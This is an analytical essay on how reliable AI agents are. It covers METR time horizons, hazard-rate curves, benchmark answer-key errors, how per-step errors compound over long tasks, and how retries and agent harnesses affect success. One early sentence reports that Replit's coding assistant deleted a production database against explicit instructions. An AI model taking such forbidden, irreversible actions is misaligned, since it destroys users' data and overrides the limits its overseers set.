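The tracker's results support the reply. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 52.8% have outcome consistencies of 0.55 and 0.73. Among three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80%, discrimination ranges from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.66.

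Rabanser and colleagues also expect accuracy to stay well below 100% because designers keep making harder benchmarks. This is a good point about benchmarks but a weaker one about jobs, since handling airline refunds doesn't get harder each time a new model comes out. More capable agents could become reliable at one job after another while remaining unreliable at the hardest work they can do.

High accuracy also doesn't limit the damage from the remaining failures. In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted an entire production database, although its instructions explicitly forbade such changes. An agent that did this once in a hundred tasks would be 99% accurate, but few companies would let it work unsupervised. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful to a person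 who reviews its work.

### Four successes in a row on METR's tasks

*The reliability gap*, a preprint by Merlet Echavarría (2026), relates reliability to task length, which GAIA and τ-bench don't do. It fits a curve to pass^4 instead of average success in METR's data. The 50% horizon on this curve is the task length at which an agent succeeds in all four runs half the time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that this horizon is on average 2.33 times shorter than the usual 50% horizon in METR's original data and 2.39 times shorter in the expanded suite of January 2026.

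A model with a two-hour horizon has a four-run horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it succeeds four times in a row 50% of the time on tasks of that length. If its success rate falls with task length as steeply as is typical of real models, it succeeds in about 68% of single runs on 50-minute tasks. If it had that same 68% chance on every 50-minute task, it would succeed four times in a row only 21% of the time. The 50% figure is higher because agents usually get the same result each time they repeat one of METR's tasks.

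This horizon measures something different from METR's 80% horizon, which would be about 24 minutes for the same model. The 80% horizon requires a higher average success rate, but it does not require the agent to succeed four times in a row on any particular share of the tasks. Forecasters therefore cannot assume that it measures whether an agent can repeat its successes.

A factor of 2.4 is about one and a quarter doublings of the time horizon. That much growth took about eight months at the average rate since 2019, and less than four months at the rate since 2024. By this measure, the reliability gap is small compared with the growth in time horizons over several years.

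An average over models doesn't show whether the gap is narrowing. Zhao's estimates imply a factor of about 2.5 for the typical model in the expanded suite and about 2.0 for the typical frontier model (defined by Zhao as one with a horizon of at least 100 minutes). Better models may be more consistent, but the pattern could also come from where METR's tasks lie relative to each model's horizon, so Zhao does not interpret it.

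These estimates also assume that runs of the same task are independent apart from the task's difficulty. If several runs failed together because of a shared server problem, the agent would look more consistent than it is. Zhao looked for such a pattern by comparing runs that METR started together with runs it started at different times. There was no clear sign of one, but the test would often have missed a moderate effect. (Zhao mainly studies whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task, which affects how success falls as tasks get longer.)

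### Why 99% reliability is hard to measure

Some jobs demand far more reliability than four successes in a row demonstrate. METR thinks measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 diverse tasks at each task length, but its entire expanded suite has 228.

METR doesn't explain how it arrived at 300, but simple probability gives the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time will get through 300 independent tasks without a failure with probability

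0.99^300 = 5%

A perfect record on 300 tasks rules out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Showing 99.9% reliability would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure, and each additional nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, would take ten times as many. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is far beyond what anyone could establish by running an agent on test tasks.

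Running a few tasks many times can miss failures that a larger set of tasks could reveal. Suppose an agent always fails on one kind of task that makes up 1% of its work. A benchmark of 10 randomly chosen tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, in which case repeating the benchmark will never reveal the weakness. This is why METR asks for diverse and realistic tasks.

Errors in the benchmark also limit the reliability it can measure. If the scoring rejects correct work on 2% of tasks at every length, even a perfect agent scores 98%. No agent's curve would reach 99%, so METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero.

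Such errors also hide differences between agents that are already very reliable. With 2% of the tasks faulty, an agent that truly succeeds 99% of the time scores 97.0%, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time scores 97.9%. The second agent fails a tenth as often, but its measured failure rate is only 30% lower.

Many benchmarks have far more errors than this, as the audits of SWE-bench and FrontierMath found. The 24 faulty airline tasks in τ-bench made up 48% of the original set. If all of them rejected correct work, a perfect agent would have scored 52%.

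Rabanser and colleagues compared results on the full set of airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. Agents were generally much more accurate without the faulty tasks, and predictability improved more than any other part of reliability. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that answers a task correctly five times is marked wrong all five times if the answer key is wrong, which counts as perfect consistency. A wrong answer key can therefore lower one measure of reliability, pass^k, while raising or preserving another, outcome consistency.

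Researchers can reduce the problem by manually checking failures, which takes little work when an agent fails only a few times in 300 tasks. They would still miss tasks that accept wrong work, because the benchmark records that work as successful.

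## How success falls as tasks get longer

Testing 99% reliability directly takes so many tasks that analysts instead estimate it by extending a curve from success rates they can measure. They have fitted three different curves to METR's results. The curves nearly match around 50% success, where data are plentiful, but for the same model one gives a 99% horizon of minutes and another gives a few seconds.

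### A constant chance of failure

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He took it from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord suggested that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant, like that of a radioactive atom. The agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon h:

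S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Task length here means the time a human takes, as in METR's formula.

Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and the agent must get every one right. If the subtasks are equally long and the agent has the same independent chance of failing each one, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that completes a day's work 50% of the time would then complete two days' work only 25% of the time, because it has to succeed on both days. If this explanation is right, agents also rarely recover from their mistakes.

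The formula has only one parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

Ord drew these curves over METR's results and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's logistic curves, better for some models and worse for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes, whereas the formula gives about a third.

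The people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded more often on long tasks than they would have under a constant hazard. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give about 6%. People may be better than AI models at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human results also combine people of different ability, and the most able would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

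Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested Ord's curve on another set of tasks. Project Euler is a website of problems that require both mathematics and programming, each with a single numerical answer. They used 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems and estimated each problem's length from the solving times of the five fastest humans. When they grouped the problems by length, the logarithm of the success rate fell almost in a straight line as length increased, as it would under a constant hazard. The median R² was 0.92 across 22 model configurations, though averaging within groups raises this figure by removing noise.

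The result supports the exponential curve more than it supports Ord's explanation, which treats a task as a chain of subtasks. Holmes and Schmitt point out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on one correct insight rather than a long derivation without errors. Success can therefore fall exponentially even when a chain of subtasks describes the work poorly.

### A falling chance of failure

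In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his hypothesis was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data with the Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k, to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the hazard 100 minutes into a task is about a sixth of the hazard at one minute. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task will probably finish it.

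Ord was convinced because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter to adjust always fits at least as well.

If an agent's hazard falls during a task, it succeeds on more long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon and a constant hazard, but it is less reliable on very short ones. With a 50% horizon of one hour and k of 0.6, it succeeds on 35% of two-hour tasks instead of 25%, but its 99% horizon is 3 seconds instead of 52.

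Hamilton's values of k changed little as models improved, but newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task. The web version of *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that halving the hazard everywhere doubles the horizon at every success rate, whatever the shape of the curve, and that no other change does. METR's 50% and 80% horizons had doubled every 212 and 213 days respectively, which is what a uniform reduction in hazard would produce. If the pattern also holds at 99%, the 99% horizon is short but grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

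### The hardest subtask

METR chose its logistic curve because it fits the data reasonably well. In *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton offers a reason why success might follow that curve. A longer task has more subtasks, so it is more likely to include a particularly hard one. Hilton's model treats the whole task as being as difficult as its hardest subtask.

Suppose someone draws M random numbers for an AI model and T random numbers for a task, all from the same range, and the model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The largest of all M + T numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of success is M/(M + T). A task that is twice as long gets twice as many draws. With h as the length at which the chances are even, this gives

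S(t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is METR's logistic curve with its steepness, b, equal to 1.

Hilton compared this prediction with METR's fitted curves. For 14 AI models, b ranged from 0.71 to 1.13 and was usually a little below 1. Errors in the measured task lengths would flatten the curves, which could explain why b was usually below 1. For people, b was 0.56.

Hilton acknowledges that a constant hazard leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors, and that his own model leaves out failures on subtasks other than the hardest. Ord replied in the comments that it would be more natural for the agent to face subtasks of varying difficulty one after another. Ord's model would then be the extreme where all subtasks are equally difficult, and a version of Hilton's would be the extreme where a single subtask determines whether the agent succeeds.

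The two explanations are very different, but they give similar horizons at high reliability. The 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon under a constant hazard and 1/99 under Hilton's model. Their predictions differ much more for long tasks. On a task eight times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent would succeed 0.4% of the time under a constant hazard and 11% of the time under Hilton's model.

### From 289 minutes to seven seconds

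On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, according to METR. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as those of older models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. A logistic curve through these two points has a steepness of

b = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585

and its 99% horizon is

289 × (1/99)^(1/0.585) ≈ 0.11 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

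With a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the 99% horizon is 289 × 0.0145, or about 4 minutes. The table also includes Hilton's model and a Weibull curve through the same two points, with a shape parameter k of about 0.48.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 10% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 16 hours |
| Hilton's model (b = 1) | 72 minutes | 3 minutes | 43 hours |
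| Logistic, b = 0.585 | 27 minutes | 7 seconds | 206 hours |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 minutes | 2.5 seconds | 59 hours |

Nobody has measured any of the 99% horizons in the table. Even the 27-minute figure comes from METR's fitted curve rather than a separate measurement. The 10% horizons are just as uncertain, because METR has no tasks longer than about 30 hours and so couldn't check three of the four.

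In this example, the steepness of the curve matters much more than the choice between logistic and Weibull. The two can differ more when analysts fit each curve to all the data. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is then a twentieth of the logistic curve's, although the logistic curve fits slightly better overall. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

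The steepness depends on small details of the fit. Zhao fitted a logistic curve to the public data from the same suite, using a procedure that differs from METR's in several respects, and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes for Opus 4.5, with b almost exactly 1. The 99% horizon on that curve is about 80 seconds, which is 12 times as long as METR's, even though the 50% horizon is less than half of METR's.

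Ord also found the estimate for Opus 4.5 puzzling. The model's strong result at 50% and ordinary result at 80% had led him to expect a low k, like that of humans, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other AI models. Ord suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle the question.

### Why failures on easy tasks matter so much

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR explains how a few unexpected failures on very short tasks can flatten the logistic curve. The curve quickly approaches 100% on these tasks, but models occasionally fail even trivial ones. METR fits each curve by maximising its likelihood, which heavily penalises failures where the curve predicts near-certain success. A failure where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success lowers the log-likelihood by ln(1,000), or 6.9, ten times as much as a failure where it gives 50%. The fitting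 procedure reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR showed with Claude Opus 4.6 that a strictly better record can produce a shorter 50% horizon. The model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By METR's formula, the implied 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to about 4 minutes.

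Occasional failures on easy tasks should still count, because a 99% standard is meant to catch them. The problem is that the formula also counts them as evidence about tasks that take many hours. METR tried a version of the curve that never rises above 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. An agent with this ceiling has no 99.9% horizon, because its success rate never exceeds 99.5%, even on the shortest tasks.

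METR compared 11 alternatives to its usual fit, including the Weibull curve and several methods that assume no formula. For Opus 4.6, the choice of method changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The choice mattered less for most other models, whose horizons were further from the longest tasks in the suite.

METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it from the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate. This suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise, perhaps including the unusually flat curve of Opus 4.5. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual curve, so this test doesn't show which of the two is better either.

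Inaccurate task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated, because the highest values in noisy data usually are.

METR tried to correct for this by adding noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. After the correction, four curves gave 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain. It considers task selection a larger source of error than the choice of curve. For example, removing the roughly 15% of tasks that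 are public lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because that excludes a few machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well.

### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

METR's formula depends only on a task's length, but some ten-minute tasks are much harder for AI than others. Jonas Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed the data with an item-response model in which difficulty depends partly on length and partly on an amount that varies randomly between tasks. This random variation was large enough that a sizeable share of the tasks were as hard for the models as typical tasks 22 times as long.

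Moss distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which its average success rate across all tasks of that length is 80%. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of success on a third of the ten-minute tasks, 80% on another third and 20% on the rest. The typical success rate is 80%, but the average is only 66%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones can raise it. At 50%, the effects of the easy and hard tasks cancel out, so both definitions give the same horizon.

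Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were close to typical horizons and therefore about ten times too long for anyone who wants to know how often a model will succeed. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's published 80% horizon was 15 minutes. Moss's estimates were 21 minutes for the typical horizon and 0.8 minutes for the marginal one.

A METR researcher objected in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks of each length already lower it. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to call METR's method typical, but he did not accept that it was marginal either, and he did not withdraw his estimates. The post still describes METR's horizons as roughly typical.

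A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition. His 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were about a tenth as long. He thinks the two models differ because of tasks whose lengths researchers only estimated. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as differences in difficulty, so tasks of the same length seem to vary more in difficulty than they do.

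METR's later comparison of methods is further evidence against Moss's figure. One method smooths a model's average success rate across tasks of similar length, without assuming a formula or estimating task difficulties. The marginal horizon is supposed to describe this average. For Opus 4.6, this method gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 from the logistic curve. METR's 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a tenfold error in this direction seems unlikely.

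The other half of Moss's argument, that four differently shaped trends fit the data equally well, has held up better. The linear trend in ability means that horizons grow exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months, while the quadratic and power-law trends accelerate. The table shows when the average forecast for each trend reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years of human work.

| Shape of the trend | One month at 50% | 125 years at 50% | One month at 80%, typical | One month at 80%, marginal |
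|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power-law | January 2028 | June 2030 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | February 2028 | January 2029 |

The fourth shape levels off and almost never reaches either threshold. The other three differ by up to 10 months at the first threshold and by 31 months at the second.

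Moss's marginal horizons are very short, but they delay the one-month date by only 11 to 20 months compared with the typical horizons, because they lower the trend without reducing its slope. All these forecasts are less certain than they look, because Moss treated the human times as exact.

The METR researcher suggested that results going back to 2019 would favour a linear trend or one that accelerates slightly. Moss repeated the analysis with the older models and still found that the four shapes fitted almost equally well. None of them properly captured the visible change of pace around 2024.

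### A falling hazard or a mixture of tasks

Differences in difficulty also undermine Hamilton's conclusion that the hazard falls during a task. Ord had raised the problem in a footnote to his first paper. If every task has a constant hazard, but some are easier per minute than others, the average success rate falls more slowly than an exponential curve.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes:

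| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0% | 25% |

The agent's successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy ones. An analyst who saw only the average would therefore conclude that the agent's chance of failing drops from 27% in the first half hour to about 4% per half hour between the fourth and eighth hours, even though the agent does not become less likely to fail as it works.

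Zhao proves that this problem affects every horizon curve of the kind METR fits. Under a standard model of mixed difficulty, a logistic curve with steepness b can result from any within-task k of at least b. If b is below 1, as in METR's original fit for Opus 4.5, the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. In a simulation with a constant hazard and tasks of mixed difficulty, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, slightly below Hamilton's typical value for real models.

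Running the same task repeatedly can distinguish between the two explanations. In the example, two runs on a one-hour task both succeed 84% of the time if the task is easy and 6% if it is hard, for an average of 45%. A single run on a two-hour task has the same average success rate because, with a constant hazard, doing one hour of work twice carries the same risk as doing two hours once.

If the hazard fell during a task, failure would be less likely in the second hour than in the first. A run of a two-hour task would then be more likely to succeed than two runs of a one-hour task would be to both succeed, so a single task would have to be longer than two hours to be as risky as the pair. If the hazard rose, the matching task would be shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the matching task is 2^(1/k) times as long as the original, so comparing the success curve for single runs with the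 curve for pairs of runs gives an estimate of k.

In METR's original data, five frontier models succeeded on both of two runs of a one-hour task about as often as on one run of a task only 1.2 to 1.35 times as long (71 to 81 minutes). The estimates of k are all above 2, and each model's 95% interval excludes a constant or falling hazard. None of Zhao's main analyses, which also covered older models, found an interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard.

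The result is less clear in the expanded January 2026 suite. Only five of the ten frontier models had enough runs from separate batches for Zhao's preferred comparison, and the intervals for three of those five exclude a constant hazard. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten models' intervals excluded it.

The estimates also need several assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

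- Runs in different batches must be independent given the task's difficulty, or the hazard may wrongly seem to rise.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length.
- Success must follow a logistic curve across tasks.
- METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun must not distort the sample. Rerunning hard long tasks more often, for example, could bias the estimate.

Even if all of these hold, a k above 1 describes what happens during a task only if a 30-minute task is like the first 30 minutes of a longer one. METR never observes the same task at two lengths. Its data would fit equally well if the difficulty of a task for AI grew faster than the time people need for it. Zhao's preprint is therefore a strong reason to doubt that Hamilton's curves show a falling hazard within tasks, but only tentative evidence that the hazard rises.

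Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran the kind of experiment that METR's data lack, although with simple artificial tasks and mostly older or smaller models. One task was to follow a hidden chain of 2 to 16 links by inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with 8 links and 13% with 16. A constant hazard would give 76% with 16, the square of 87%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant hazard would give 45%. The reported rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, but the drop for Qwen2.5-72B is too large to be chance.

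Across all four of Mittal's tasks, however, a constant hazard fit the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Mittal argues that the hazard still rises within long runs, because accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Those figures include steps after the agent's first mistake. On a task such as keeping a running balance, one early error makes later answers wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed constant.

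How much an agent gains from shorter tasks depends on whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If a task on which an agent succeeds half the time is cut to a tenth of its length, success rises to only 84% with k at 0.6, as in Hamilton's fits. It rises to 93% with a constant hazard, and to 99.3% with k at 2, which is lower than any of Zhao's estimates for the five models.

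## Reliability gains that headline scores may hide

A model can become much more reliable at a given task even if the ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons stays the same. On METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5, where b is 0.585 and the 50% horizon is 289 minutes, the model succeeds on 79% of 30-minute tasks. The table shows what happens after two and four doublings of the horizon, with b unchanged.

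| 50% horizon | Success on 30-minute tasks | Success on 2-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 289 minutes | 79% | 63% | 43% |
| 19 hours | 89% | 79% | 63% |
| 77 hours | 95% | 89% | 79% |

On 30-minute tasks, the failure rate drops from 21% to 5%. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as the 80% horizon in every row, so an analyst looking only at this ratio would see no improvement. Each doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failure by 2^0.585, or 1.5. Reaching 99% success on 30-minute tasks would require about eight doublings from the first row. That would take two years if the horizon doubled every 89 days, or four and a half years if it doubled every 207 days.

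### Has the ratio stayed constant?

In METR's original study, the 50% and 80% time horizons grew at almost the same rate. When the 80% horizon doubles, the success rate on tasks as long as the old horizon must have risen above 80%, so the average failure rate on tasks of that length has already fallen.

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found similar growth on a wider range of work. It combined METR's data with results on bug repairs, machine-learning competitions, office tasks and cybersecurity challenges. An item-response model estimated each task's difficulty from which AIs had solved it, and METR's human completion times were used to convert difficulty into minutes. The best models had a 50% horizon of about two hours and an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every 6 months. The 80% horizon doubled about every 6 months according to the text, but about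 every 7 according to a figure caption. If 7 is right, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon would grow by a factor of 1.8 in three years.

The two rates match partly because of the method. The item-response model gives each task's success curve the same steepness for every AI. If the curves were also equally steep across tasks, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, whatever the data. Liu and colleagues also reduced METR's repeated runs to a single pass or fail for each model and task, so their results cannot show whether models have become more consistent from run to run.

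Individual models can depart from the trend. Liu and colleagues placed OpenAI's o3 below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 80% success. If Naam reads OpenAI's chart correctly, the 80% horizon on the company's own research tasks hardly changed in the first half of 2026.

Scores on fixed sets of tasks have also risen. On *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents follow detailed specifications, completion scores rise by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points with each month of model release date, or about 15 points a year. But part of that rise may come from tasks that earlier models could never do, which would be a gain in capability rather than reliability.

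### Small gains near 100%

A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99.5% adds only 1.5 points to a score but removes three quarters of the errors. On a 300-question benchmark, errors would drop from about 6 to 1 or 2, a change that is hard to distinguish from chance.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that benchmark scores often level off at around 90% to 95%, and that the field then blames the remaining errors on faulty questions and retires the benchmark. Most developers have moved on by then, so they have little reason to eliminate the last errors.

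Vendrow and colleagues checked whether faulty questions explained those errors. They gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. On most of the benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the apparent errors. Even after the team removed or corrected these questions, no model answered every question correctly on most of the benchmarks, although some were primary-school arithmetic. Some errors were systematic. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first over 85% of the time.

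These models date from January 2025, so the study is little evidence of how reliable current models are. It does show that a retired benchmark could hide a large improvement, though it could equally hide the lack of one. To find out which, someone would have to keep running new models on the corrected questions.

A score near 100% may also depend on clean test conditions. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents on clean tasks and on the same tasks with hazards added to the environment. The five best models on the clean tasks fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. The five weakest lost about half as many points, though they had fewer to lose. For all 13 models that attempted each task four times, more of the loss came from tasks they could no longer do at all than from tasks they now did only sometimes. An evaluator who tested only the harder versions would therefore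 see many of these failures as gaps in capability.

### Moving to harder tasks

Users can also miss a gain in reliability if they give AI harder work as it improves. At the failure rates in the table above, an employer who kept assigning 30-minute tasks would see failures fall from 21% to 5%. But if the employer switched to 2-hour tasks after the first two doublings and to 8-hour tasks after the next two, the agent would fail 21% of the time throughout, and the employer might reasonably conclude that AI had not become more reliable.

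Test designers clearly do something similar. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses engineering tasks that experts wrote for codebases the agents don't know. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%, while no other model exceeded 8.6%. On *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents must work out how a circuit behaves by experimenting with its pins and then rebuild it. Opus 5.5 succeeded in both of two runs on 6 of the 18 tasks, and Astra on 5 to 7, depending on how much the agents knew at the start. Several models score above 99% on the public programming tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, so low scores on the newest tests can coexist with large gains on older ones.

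*ExpertCrowd-SWE* also shows how a headline score can hide a difference in reliability between models. Opus 5.5 has the higher average score and solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs (42% of those it solved at least once), while Opus 5.5 did so on only 9 (19%). Someone who can check several attempts would prefer Opus 5.5, while someone who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra.

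People do now give models harder tasks, which explains why the failures they notice may not decline. This increase in difficulty is better documented for tests than for everyday use. But harder tasks can't explain why Rabanser and colleagues found only small reliability gains, because they gave old and new models the same tasks.

### How small gains per step compound

Benchmarks of short tasks can understate progress on long ones. If the chance of failure is constant, as in Ord's first model, an agent that completes each step with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the length H at which the agent succeeds with probability s:

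H = ln(s)/ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5%, it has the same chance of completing a 138-step task. Its score on a benchmark of single steps would rise by only half a point, although it can handle tasks twice as long. Raising accuracy by another quarter of a point, to 99.75%, would double the length again.

The task length doubles at every success rate, not only at 50%. It goes from 22 steps to 44 at 80% success, but only from one step to two at 99%. An agent can therefore handle much longer tasks and still be unfit for work that demands 99% reliability.

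Sinha and colleagues tested models over long sequences of steps with a deliberately simple task. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out known instructions.

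In this experiment, all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer before making one, a gain that a short benchmark would miss because smaller models could already do a single step almost perfectly.

Accuracy also fell as a run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors a model's earlier answers contained, the more likely it was to make another, so the length of the conversation was not the only problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

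Reasoning models did not have this weakness. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task, makes it less likely to continue a pattern of errors. Another possible reason is that the software removes the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model starts each turn fresh.

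In one test, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432. If the chance of an error was the same at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900, which means they were about 99.99% and 99.95% accurate per step. Hardly any benchmark of short tasks could detect that difference.

The improvement on this task is real, but the task is much simpler than most work, in which steps vary in number and difficulty and an agent can sometimes notice and undo a mistake. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after an error and that larger open models were only somewhat more accurate per step (accuracy had a correlation of 0.36 with the logarithm of model size).

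Compounding also gives no reason to raise a forecast that already uses time horizons. METR's measure would include the longer tasks directly, so adding an allowance for compounding would count the same gain twice. The argument is useful mainly against forecasters who conclude that progress has slowed because scores on short tasks have leveled off.

### Checking, retrying and voting

A system that checks its work can be more reliable than a single run of the model inside it. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, and an automatic test catches 90% of its failures and never rejects correct work. If the agent retries until the test accepts its work, the accepted work is right

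0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 97.6%

of the time. More retries can't improve on this, because the remaining errors are the ones that the test misses. The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. On a task that the agent can never do, retrying only gives it more opportunities to slip a wrong answer past the test.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much an agent harness helps when models write code for finite element analysis, a way of simulating physical objects such as bridges. It compared single-pass answers with work in two harnesses, using five runs per task and 102 combinations of model and task for each harness:

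| Change from single-pass answers | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds more often on a task it already did sometimes | 31 | 22 |
| Succeeds on a task it never did before | 10 | 9 |
| Succeeds less often, but still sometimes | 11 | 13 |
| No longer succeeds at all | 1 | 5 |

Most of the benefit was therefore greater reliability rather than new capability, though the harnesses also made some results worse. With only five runs per task, chance could account for some of the gains and some of the losses.

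Retrying helps more when the model learns whether it was right. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran tests at the UK AI Security Institute that let models submit up to 999 answers in a single run. After each submission, the model learned either whether its answer was correct or only that it had been saved, depending on the condition. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised the success rate by 25 points with correctness feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 and 13 points.

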